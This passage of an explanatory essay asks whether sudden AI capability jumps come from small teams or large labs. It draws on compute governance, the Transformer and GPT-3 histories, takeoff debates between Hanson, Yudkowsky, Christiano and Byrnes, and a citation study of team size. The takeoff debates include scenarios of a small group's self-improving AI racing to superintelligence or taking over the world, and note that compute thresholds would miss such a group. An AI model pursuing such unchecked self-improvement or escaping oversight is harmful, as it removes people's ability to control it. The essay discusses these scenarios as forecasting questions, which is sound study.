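# Small Teams or Large Labs as the Source of Sudden Jumps in AI Capability

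## The question and the terms it depends on

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly gradual, but occasionally there is a capability jump, an advance that arrives well ahead of the earlier trend. A jump may start with a small team, meaning a handful of researchers, or in a large lab, meaning an organisation with hundreds or more of technical staff and its own large computing clusters. A 2019 citation study found that small teams tend to disrupt science while large teams develop existing ideas. If that holds for AI too, the next jump is more likely to come from a small team than from a large lab.

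The answer matters to regulators because computing hardware is the part of AI development they can most easily see. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data and algorithms are hard to control because people can share them easily, whereas large-scale training takes a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips from a supply chain that a few firms dominate. This reasoning supports a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Such a rule covers large labs almost by definition. It does much less about a group that gets a dangerous result with modest hardware, and Sastry and colleagues list low-compute models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of their approach.

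The answer also matters to forecasters, who disagree about the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If jumps need giant training runs, chip orders and building sites give outsiders some warning. If a jump needs only an idea, the warning could be short, unless the idea does little until somebody runs it on a large cluster. AI might also speed up the research that produces better AI. Writing in the *Notes* of the AI evaluator METR in July 2026, Whitfill and Cunningham discussed a model of whether that feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

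### Compute and algorithmic progress

Compute is the computation that developers use to train, test or run AI. They count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication or one addition. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes the total number of operations from the speed of the hardware, calling them "total operations" and "hardware capacity". Eight chips running for a year perform as many operations as 2,920 chips of the same kind running for a day. But some ideas take few operations to test and still require a lot of hardware. The owner of the eight chips could not properly test a method for spreading one model across a thousand processors, even if the test took only minutes.

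Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less compute. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If a compute threshold stays fixed, developers can therefore build more capable models each year without crossing it.

What should count as a method is less obvious. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. The experiment went no higher than 10^19 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, so the split may differ in the largest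 systems. Still, counting only new network designs as algorithmic progress would leave out what was, in this test, the larger part.

### Three meanings of size

"Small" may refer to the number of authors on a paper, the staff of the organisation that employs them, or the compute available to them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind most modern language models, and whether it counts as small-team work depends on which meaning is used. The paper has eight authors, so a citation study would class it as the work of a small team. All eight did the work at Google, one of the largest technology companies in the world. They trained their models on one machine with 8 graphics processors (GPUs), which a university department could have afforded.

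The Transformer counts as the work of a small team by number of authors and by compute, but clearly not by the size of Google's staff. An official monitoring big companies would have had Google on the list, but one monitoring big training runs would have seen nothing unusual.

The opposite mismatch is also possible, because an organisation with few employees can rent or borrow an enormous amount of compute. Another weakness of author counts is that they partly reflect custom. Some papers list the engineers who kept the cluster running and the staff who studied possible misuse, while others list only the people who designed the method.

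### From the Transformer to GPT-3

The term "source" is just as ambiguous. It can mean the moment somebody has the idea, the first demonstration that it works, the building of a scaled-up system, or the moment outsiders notice. For the Transformer, these events were spread over years, and some happened outside Google.

Before 2017 the leading translation systems were mostly recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors cannot split the work within a sentence. Researchers already had a mechanism, attention, that lets a network relate any two words at any distance, but they nearly always used it with a recurrent network. "Attention Is All You Need" credits Jakob Uszkoreit, in a footnote, with the proposal to replace the recurrent part with attention, and Noam Shazeer with the model's particular form of attention.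 With the recurrent part gone, the number of steps that must run in sequence no longer grows with the length of the sentence, which suits parallel hardware. The idea therefore came from one or two people, who were reworking a mechanism that others had published.

The demonstration took the whole team of eight. Their larger model scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, about 2 points above the best earlier system. Training it took 3.5 days. The smaller model is arguably more telling: after 12 hours and 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP it scored 27.3, which also beat the earlier record, held by a combination of several models that had used about 23 times as much compute. (On English-to-French the smaller model lagged behind its rivals, and only the larger one set a record.)

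Barnett estimates that training every model in the Transformer paper, including the variants trained for comparison, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. The team used at least that much, since published papers leave out failed and preliminary runs. Sastry and colleagues still cite the Transformer as a case where human skill was the decisive input, because its inventors had roughly the same data and compute as earlier researchers.

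Two points of BLEU made for a good translation paper and hardly for a capability jump in AI as a whole. The system that many people would call a jump came three years later from another company. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a Transformer with about 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. That was ten times as many as in any earlier model of its kind. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The paper's estimate of the compute is simple enough to repeat. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the training procedure triples this, which makes 6 operations:

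6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

This is nearly 8,000 times Barnett's figure for the whole Transformer paper. Microsoft provided the GPU cluster. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, none of whom was among the eight at Google.

Brown and colleagues describe their approach to GPT-3 as a relatively straightforward scaling up of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model. This slightly understates the work involved. According to the paper's list of contributions, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, six people tuned the clusters so that the largest models would run efficiently, and another wrote fast low-level code for the GPUs. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that a participant in a discussion of GPT-3 likened the effort to particle accelerator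 experiments, which need many people with different skills. GPT-3 also extended a series of Transformer language models to which several organisations had contributed, and which Brown and colleagues trace from 100 million parameters through 1.5 billion to 17 billion before their own.

For outsiders, the answer depends on the group. Participants in the same discussion found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come from just a bigger model and more data. Most of the public noticed only at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, more than five years after the Transformer paper.

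People who credit this jump to a small team date it to 2017, while those who credit massive compute date it to 2020, so the two groups may agree on all the facts. For policy, the later date probably matters more if the finished system is what's dangerous, and the earlier one if the aim is to anticipate what is coming.

### Measuring a discontinuity

The phrase "well ahead of the earlier trend" can be made more exact. AI Impacts is a research group that examined the history of technology for clues about AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would suggest, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came.

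AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A trend stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later a new development reaches 800. At the old rate those 200 units would have taken 100 years, and they took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95

AI Impacts calls anything from 10 to 100 years moderate and anything from 100 years up large, so this case is only just moderate. Subtracting the elapsed time avoids counting a development as a jump when it merely catches up with the trend. If the same 200 units had arrived after a century without progress, the result would be 100 − 100 = 0.

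The researcher also has to decide what the trend was. AI Impacts normally chooses between a straight line and exponential growth. If the quantity in the example had been growing by a third of one per cent a year (the same 2 units, starting from 600), the step to 800 would be a discontinuity of about 81 years. Where the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a new point can lie far from the fitted line without being very surprising, so AI Impacts reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from an established trend.

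Measuring jumps in years of progress sets a high bar in a field that moves as fast as AI. By one estimate, compute requirements fall threefold each year, so a method that cut them threefold overnight would equal about one year of progress. To count as even a moderate discontinuity, it would have to deliver ten years of progress at once, a cut by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. Advances much smaller than that can still alarm regulators.

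Whether progress looks sudden also depends on what one measures. GPT-3's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, stayed close to the curve traced by smaller models. But on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% when given a few examples, against a previous best of 68.0%. The gap between the two measures has persisted. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers.

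A trend can speed up without any single model being a discontinuity. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A speed-up in industry-wide data can also come from one developer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), looked at each developer separately and found that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, while Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025.

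All of this relies on data available to outsiders, and AI Impacts records an advance at the date by which it is known to have happened. For frontier labs, the large labs that train the most capable models of the day, that date may be later than the advance itself. OpenAI published its pretraining losses only in November 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used them to calculate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss had been falling 7.1 times as fast since February as it had from 2022 until then. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data. They have a commercial reason not to. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer view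 of the company's position.

The February date also doesn't establish when the underlying advances happened. Another pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research progress to larger training runs in quick succession. gw offers this as the default explanation until someone finds a better one, but doesn't claim to know that it is true. If gw is right, many of the ideas behind the sharpest recent bend in the data were up to two years old when the bend occurred, and outsiders saw it about nine months later.

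## Arguments from theory about who makes the next jump

Before the Transformer existed, people were already arguing about whether a small group could produce a sudden jump. In 2011, the economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street (*Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*). Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI. He expected what he called "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a programming team finds some deep insights, works on them in private and builds an AI that can rewrite its own code. The AI then improves itself very quickly. Hanson thought the chance of this was small but worth guarding against.

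### Yudkowsky and Hanson on what makes a mind powerful

Yudkowsky's case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

- Intelligence depends on a small number of deep insights.
- Finding them takes very good researchers who are free to explore, more than it takes large numbers of people or computers.
- A team can use what everyone else publishes while keeping its own insights private.
- An AI built on the insights could absorb human knowledge from the internet and then improve itself far faster than people could improve it.
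- Therefore one small team could pull ahead of the rest of the world.

He supported the claim about insights by pointing to the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. He took at least 90% of that to be junk, and the rest has to specify the whole body as well as the brain. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of causality, but admitted that the number was largely intuition. He also compared humans with chimpanzees. The two have nearly the same brain areas and diverged only about five million years ago, yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science, so a modest change in design had apparently made an enormous difference in results.

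Hanson replied that a mind is powerful mainly because of its content, the many things it knows and routines it can use. He compared it to a city. A planner could build a New York with better-placed roads and subways in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York is valuable for the many people already in it doing particular things. Similarly, he argued, an AI in a basement would start so far behind civilisation that a better design could hardly close the gap. Humans did overtake chimpanzees, but Hanson attributed this to language, which let people accumulate culture, and asked how many more changes of that kind remained.

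Language models provide some support for both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's. They get most of their ability from a huge amount of human text, which is content in Hanson's sense. But one design, the Transformer, turned out to suit a very wide range of tasks, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about insights, the team that finds them could work inside a large lab. He expects a small team because of his premise about researchers. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he said he was not very afraid of governments, because he did not think that either "warm bodies" or "warm computers" would solve the problem. He imagined the first working prototype running on a two-gigahertz processor, so he expected the team to have little compute as well as few staff. GPT-3 counts against this part of the argument, since OpenAI got most of the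 improvement by applying more compute to a known design.

Hanson argued that the value of innovation in general comes mostly from many small improvements, which people in different places make and copy from one another. A project that works alone gives up others' help, so it needs a huge advantage just to keep pace. His example was programming languages, which improve faster when they have more users. Even the greatest economic changes in history gave only a limited lead to the places where they began. Edinburgh, for example, gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution, but it didn't take over the world.

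Yudkowsky answered that AI projects resembled species, which don't exchange genes, rather than participants in a trading economy, because they mostly wrote their own code and used little of what others had developed. This was a fair description in 2011, but it doesn't fit the history of the Transformer, in which Google's researchers reworked a published mechanism and several other organisations then built on the result. It may fit again if frontier labs publish less.

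Hanson later restated his view in terms of how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of its value arrives in a few big pieces. Yudkowsky had argued that AI advances come in big lumps, citing AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game Go without human examples and surpassed all earlier systems. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed checking whether machine learning citations are unusually concentrated on a few papers, as they should be if the field is unusually lumpy. He expected that they were not. But he noted that citations might track only the rank of an advance within its field, in which case a field with a few giant advances would have the same citation pattern as any other.

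### Christiano on crowded fields

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, also expects gradual progress. The core argument of his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, debated in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), has two premises. The first is that before anybody has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one. If both are true, the better AI will arrive in a world that has already changed a great deal, and its makers will have a limited lead.

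Christiano expects the worse version to come first because AI is a crowded and profitable field. When an invention would be worth a lot of money, many people look for it, and they find the easy improvements early. In a further exchange with Yudkowsky, he said that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of work. The more people have searched an area, the more work he expects a large improvement to take. This favours organisations that can pay for the work.

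Yudkowsky accepts that there is almost always a precursor, but doubts that it has nearly the same effects. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability. The first nuclear reactor produced hardly any power an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, even though it was already close to sustaining one. Christiano had addressed the related example of chimpanzees and humans in his essay, arguing that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI developers are trying to make every version of their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the example still proves that a small design change can produce many abilities at once.

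A reader of the debate raised a different objection, that whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. When the Wright brothers began, many people were working on flight if balloons and airships count, but arguably few were working on heavier-than-air flight. A small team could likewise be alone in working on a new method, even though AI as a whole is very crowded. Christiano answered that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in an important area people notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes. He allowed that a large private project might put in 20 person-years before announcing anything, so that outsiders would see a jump where its own staff had seen steady progress. He thought such cases were becoming rare, but OpenAI's long delay in publishing its pretraining losses is a reason to doubt that.

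General patterns can't settle whether a particular algorithm exists. Rob Bensinger made this point in a discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, about a hypothetical method that could reason about science as well as a person without much compute. Whether such a method is within reach is a fact about the physical world. Forecasting still requires a starting estimate, and a low one seems reasonable. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the base rate of large discontinuities very low for technology in general, and notes that society has invented many simple things before.

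### Byrnes's simple algorithm

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the most detailed recent case for small groups. Its author, Steven Byrnes, studies how an AI built on the same principles as the brain might behave. Byrnes starts from the view that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that is simple enough to fit in the genome and that no one yet understands. If that is correct, there is a simple and very powerful method that no one has found yet.

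The argument for a small group rests on three further premises. Byrnes believes that language models lack this core and will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every domain. He also expects the new method to need very little compute, roughly one gaming GPU even to train a human-level system from scratch. Finally, once the method did anything impressive, superintelligence would take only about 0 to 30 person-years of further research and would arrive within two years. A group with few staff and little compute could therefore go from obscurity to superintelligence with essentially no warning.

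The compute claim can be put in numbers. Byrnes expects the new method to need at least 1,000 times less training compute than the language models of 2022, and takes GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as the example. That leaves at most 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a sixteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, for a couple of weeks. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so at full speed the total would be:

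10 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 1.2 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

The two estimates agree. If they are right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford a run of that size, and regulators could hardly track it. But both are estimates of how much computation the brain's method requires, and nobody yet knows what that method is.

Byrnes complains that most safety researchers treat the small-group scenario as a joke, and gives Christiano as an example. An early version of his post *Foom & Doom 1* had Christiano calling Yudkowsky's expectation a failed prediction, which a commenter disputed. Christiano had written that Yudkowsky incorrectly predicted that physicists would be wrong about the Higgs boson, and, as a separate item, that Yudkowsky had said real AI would probably come from a small group. "Incorrectly" applied only to the Higgs prediction. Byrnes changed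 the wording, and the post now describes the remark as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement. Elsewhere Christiano did write that nine people taking over the world with AI looked even more "improbable and crazy" than at the time of the debate, because AI projects had become billion-dollar affairs. But he does not dismiss the kind of world Yudkowsky imagines, and has put its chance at perhaps 10 to 20%.

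Byrnes has two answers to Christiano's argument. First, he responds to the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but argues that a valuable result can stay hidden for a long time and still look simple in hindsight. He lists a few inventions that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Second, he doesn't expect language models to find the new method by themselves, because he thinks they will remain ordinary research tools, like search engines. If he is wrong about that, large labs would have an advantage in the search, since they can run the most copies.

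His other answer concerns speed. Christiano's side can argue that machines' advantages, such as running faster or in many copies, will make up for the weaknesses of early versions, so AI will pass through the human range gradually. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs a bottleneck, some ingredient that developers can improve only slowly. It must be mild enough to let the method do impressive things and severe enough to keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one that fits.

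### Whether a new method would blend in

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that compute efficiency would be a bottleneck. Early versions of the new method might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Until then, the method would work only on large clusters. The commenter therefore expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody with far more hardware will have trained a system that automates much of AI research. On this account, even a method that eventually needs little compute would have its first major effect in a large lab.

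The new method could also be combined with existing models. Researchers might add an early version to a language model, or train the new system partly by imitating human text, to make it useful sooner. Its benefits would then arrive gradually, and outsiders might see somewhat faster progress instead of a jump.

Byrnes doesn't expect imitation to help. A language model repeats what it has often seen people say in a given context, whereas a person who hears something puzzling will ask what it means. He thinks learning to understand things is a different process from learning to repeat them, and that mixing in imitation would hold back understanding. The commenter replies that human brains would probably learn better if they could also absorb as much text as a language model does. Neither has experimental evidence. But developers usually try combinations, and the blending argument succeeds if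 any one of them works.

They also disagree about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that succeeded AlphaGo Zero. Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. The commenter estimates that going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would take perhaps 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI matching top human experts more generally, the commenter expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. If that rate held, the same climb of 5.5 standard deviations would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000, times as much compute. A group with ten chips could perhaps manage the lower end of the AlphaZero range by waiting or renting, but not a factor of 40,000.

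In July 2026, Byrnes added a note replying to the idea that AI always improves through a long series of algorithmic refinements. He argues that, to the extent that language models have improved this way, the gains depended on their reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like method wouldn't share. Patel and Han's finding that better data brought larger gains than better models fits his claim about language models, but it can't confirm his claim about a brain-like method, which no one has built.

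Even if Byrnes is right about the compute, his argument has another gap, because cheap training makes it possible for a small group to come first but doesn't make it likely. A large lab can afford gaming GPUs too, and can run thousands of small experiments at once. The argument therefore also depends on the large labs pursuing the wrong approach. Byrnes believes they are. He thinks the dangerous work is being done by researchers who build toy models outside the language-model mainstream and publish them openly.

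### How new a new paradigm must be

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) addresses people who think that human-level AI is far off because it needs a "new paradigm". He asks how much would have to change, and describes AI methods as a family tree that runs from neural networks in the 1950s to modern deep learning around 2010, Transformers in 2017, and training models to reason step by step in 2024. A future system might branch off at any of these points. Alexander thinks it would almost certainly use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Even Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, thinks the first human-level AI may come from within deep learning.

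Alexander estimates the timing with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In a common version, if a years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance that the next one is still more than t years away is a / (a + t). This chance is one half when t equals a, so the median wait is nine years for an advance as big as the Transformer and sixteen for one as big as deep learning. The chance that the breakthrough has arrived reaches 25% when the expression equals three quarters, which gives t = a/3. That is three years for the Transformer and a little over five for deep learning, matching Alexander's figures. The rule is crude, and the result depends on which past discoveries one counts as breakthroughs, but it does show that needing a new paradigm is compatible with getting one soon.

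Alexander notes that the Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, and that most of that time went into scaling up. The large clusters now exist, so a frontier lab willing to bet on a new idea could quickly give it enough compute. He expects labs to avoid this risk while language models keep improving, and to try the proposals they already have if progress stalls. A large lab would then make the jump, even if the idea came from elsewhere. The closer the new method is to deep learning, the more of a lab's hardware and experience carries over. Byrnes's algorithm is the exception, because it would need only ten chips and its developers wouldn't have to wait for a lab.

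### Incentives and the burden of knowledge

Economists have a standard explanation for why established firms might leave a radical idea to others. Kenneth Arrow set it out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), using the example of an invention that lowers production costs. A monopolist gains only the difference between its new profit and its old one, while a newcomer has no old profit to lose. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from its present product and would earn $150 million from a better one. The invention is worth $50 million a year to the company and up to $150 million to a newcomer.

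The argument is much weaker when the established company expects somebody else to make the invention. Suppose a newcomer with the better product would earn $110 million a year and leave the old company with $20 million. Inventing first is then worth 150 − 20 = $130 million a year to the old company, which is more than the newcomer would gain. Frontier labs compete hard with one another, so they are probably closer to this case. Alexander predicts that the labs will ignore new paradigms while the old one keeps improving, but a simpler explanation for this would be that investing more in a method that works is less risky.

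*The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (Jones, 2009) gives a reason to expect larger teams over time. As knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier. People can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists need colleagues who know the rest. Jones found that age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork had all risen among American inventors.

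For AI, this predicts more authors per project but not large clusters. Five specialists with a few chips would satisfy it. A new paradigm may also make some of the old knowledge unnecessary. Much of what an expert in translation software knew in 2010 was little use to someone training a Transformer, so newcomers had less to catch up on. The burden of knowledge is therefore probably heavier for improvements to existing systems than for the kind of break that Byrnes expects.

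### Attempts, chances and scaling

These arguments concern different quantities, which a simple model can separate. The number of ideas a group produces is its number of attempts times the chance that each one succeeds. The number of jumps also depends on who first builds each idea into a system well ahead of the trend.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 10,000 small projects, with few staff and little compute, and each has a 0.1% chance of producing an idea that could lead to a jump. Also suppose that large labs run 500 projects, each with a 1% chance.

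Small projects: 10,000 × 0.1% = 10 ideas

Large labs: 500 × 1% = 5 ideas

Small teams have supplied 10 of the 15 ideas, or 67%, because they made twenty times as many attempts, although each attempt was ten times less likely to succeed. Suppose large labs are the first to scale 12 of the 15, their own 5 and 7 from small teams. Large labs have then made 80% of the jumps. Someone who counts papers and someone who counts record-breaking systems would reach opposite conclusions from the same history.

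Changing one assumption at a time shows roughly how much each argument matters. Except where the table lists a different value, the assumption is that large labs are first to scale all their own ideas and 70% of those from small teams.

| Invented scenario | Ideas from small teams | Ideas from large labs | Small teams' share of ideas | Small teams' share of jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 5 | 67% | 20% |
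| Scaling needs little compute, so large labs are first with only 10% of small teams' ideas | 10 | 5 | 67% | 60% |
| Most ideas show their value only in large runs, so a small project's chance falls to 0.02% | 2 | 5 | 29% | 9% |
| Large labs avoid replacing their own products and try only 100 projects | 10 | 1 | 91% | 27% |

The scenario with cheap scaling is closest to Byrnes's view and is the only one in which small teams make most of the jumps. Arrow's argument has a large effect on who has the ideas but a modest effect on who makes the jumps, because labs can still adopt what others publish. Hanson and Christiano would mainly object to the totals, because they expect few ideas from anyone to be large enough for a jump. This lowers the chance per attempt for both groups but may not change their shares.

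The model treats all ideas as equally important, which they surely aren't. If one idea in fifteen matters more than the rest combined, the shares give only the odds of where it will come from. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, but large labs could use their clusters to run 10,000 more cheap experiments. At a 0.1% chance each, these would yield another 10 ideas and cut the small teams' share from 67% to 40%. The chance per attempt is probably the hardest input to estimate, since most failed projects never lead to a paper.

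## The 2019 citation study of small and large teams

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (*Nature*, 2019), Wu, Wang and Evans compared more than 65 million papers, patents and published programs from 1954 to 2014. The comparison excludes failed projects, which nobody can count. They concluded that smaller teams had tended to disrupt science and technology with new ideas, while larger teams had tended to develop existing ones. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), covers more than 50 million works and explains the methods at greater length.

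Team size in this study means the number of people credited with the work, whatever the size of their employer.

According to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, the study analyzed 44 million journal articles, 5 million US patents and 16 million software projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The articles go back to 1954 and the patents to 1976, while the software projects cover 2011 to 2014.

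Far fewer works received a score, because the scoring method needs citations and about a third of the articles had none. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, count more than 24 million scored papers. For software, Wu and colleagues treated one project as citing another if a core member had copied the other project's code while working on the first. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, the resulting network contained 26,900 projects, about one in 600 of those collected. The software result therefore depends on a small and probably unusual sample.

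### How the disruption index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith originally designed the disruption index for patents. As Leibel and Bornmann (2023) explain in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, they wanted to distinguish inventions that reinforce existing technology from inventions that challenge it, which a simple count of citations can't do. The calculation sorts later works into three groups:

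- **N_F** is the number of later works that cite the work in question but none of its sources. A high count suggests that people no longer need the sources.
- **N_B** is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its sources. A high count suggests that the work adds to a line of research that people still use.
- **N_R** is the number that cite at least one of the sources but not the work. A high count means that many people carry on with the older material and ignore the new work.

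The index is then:

(N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

It equals 1 if every later work cites the new one alone, and −1 if every later work cites it together with its sources. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper alone, 20 cite it with its sources and 120 cite only the sources:

(60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 120) = 40 / 200 = 0.2

This paper is mildly disruptive. Swapping the 60 and the 20 would change the score to −0.2, and the paper would then count as developing earlier work.

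The 120 papers that ignore the new one pull the score towards zero in both cases. Without them, the scores would be 0.5 and −0.5. This shift makes sense for a disruptive paper, which has evidently not replaced its sources for everybody. But it makes a developing paper look less developing, which Leibel and Bornmann regard as an inconsistency. The index also takes little account of how much attention a work receives. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out that a paper can score 0.33 with only three citing papers, if two cite it alone and one cites it with a source. That is higher than the disruptive paper's score in the example, even though 80 papers cite that work.

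Two physics papers with similar numbers of citations illustrate what the index is meant to measure. In 1987 Per Bak and two colleagues introduced self-organised criticality, a model of how systems such as sandpiles reach a state in which a small disturbance can set off an avalanche of any size. Most later papers that cite their paper don't cite its sources. In 1995 Davis and colleagues produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium atoms. Later papers that cite this work almost always cite the work that preceded it too. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) give the 1995 paper's score as −0.55 in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*.

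Wu and colleagues also checked the index against other judgements of importance. The Scientist reported that Nobel Prize-winning papers tended to fall in the most disruptive 2%, and review articles, which summarise existing research, in the bottom 46%. The team also asked academics for examples of disruptive and developing papers, and their answers mostly agreed with the scores, according to Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist*.

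### Disruption falls as teams grow

As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell in all three kinds of data. The 2017 preprint gives the falls as 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. However, its graphs show percentiles, and AcaWiki gives the same three numbers as percentiles for the *Nature* version. A percentile is a rank among works of the same kind, so a fall of 70 could take a paper from the 80th percentile to the 10th, which is different from a 70% fall in the score itself.

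The scores changed much less than the ranks, because most papers score close to zero and a tiny difference moves a paper past many others. In a sample of about two million papers, Wu and colleagues estimated that each additional author lowered the score by 0.00027, or about 0.013 for 49 additional authors, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the worked example, the score would drop by 0.01 if one of the 60 papers that cited none of the sources had cited one. In their 2025 reanalysis, Leibel and Bornmann found that the effect remained negative across many changes of statistical method but was so small that they questioned its practical relevance.

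For sudden jumps, the extremes matter more than the average, and small and large teams differ more at the extremes. According to the preprint, solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a hit, meaning a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely to write a hit, yet very unlikely to write a highly disruptive paper. Physics World reported the 72% and 50% figures from the *Nature* version. The gap in disruption between small and large teams was also widest among the most cited papers.

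Even with a 72% advantage, most solo papers are not highly disruptive. If 4% of papers by teams of five reached the top group, about 7% of solo papers would. The advantage per person is larger. If five people each wrote a solo paper in the time a team of five takes to write one joint paper, they would produce 5 × 1.72 = 8.6 times as many highly disruptive papers as the team. In the university's announcement, James Evans similarly advised research funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely separate projects.

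The study's large teams are also much smaller than the large labs in the AI debate. In the preprint, 98% of the articles other than reviews had ten authors or fewer. The evidence is therefore mostly about teams of one to ten authors, and very little of it is about organisations with hundreds of staff. The average article in 2014 had 5.5 authors, so even the Transformer paper, with eight, had a larger team than average.

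Wu and colleagues found this pattern in about 90% of disciplines, and disruption fell with team size in 86% of the 10,907 journals they examined. For patents, larger teams were less disruptive when the researchers used citations supplied by inventors, but the opposite was true when they used citations added by patent examiners. The preprint excludes the examiners' citations because they tend to identify competing technology rather than technology that the invention built on. This choice is reasonable, but it determined the direction of the patent result.

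### The same researcher in different teams

The pattern might arise only because people who work alone differ from those who join big projects. A theorist working alone and an experimenter at a particle accelerator would have different scores even if team size had no effect. To test this, Wu and colleagues collected the publications of 88,863 researchers from their Google Scholar profiles and compared each person's papers with one another.

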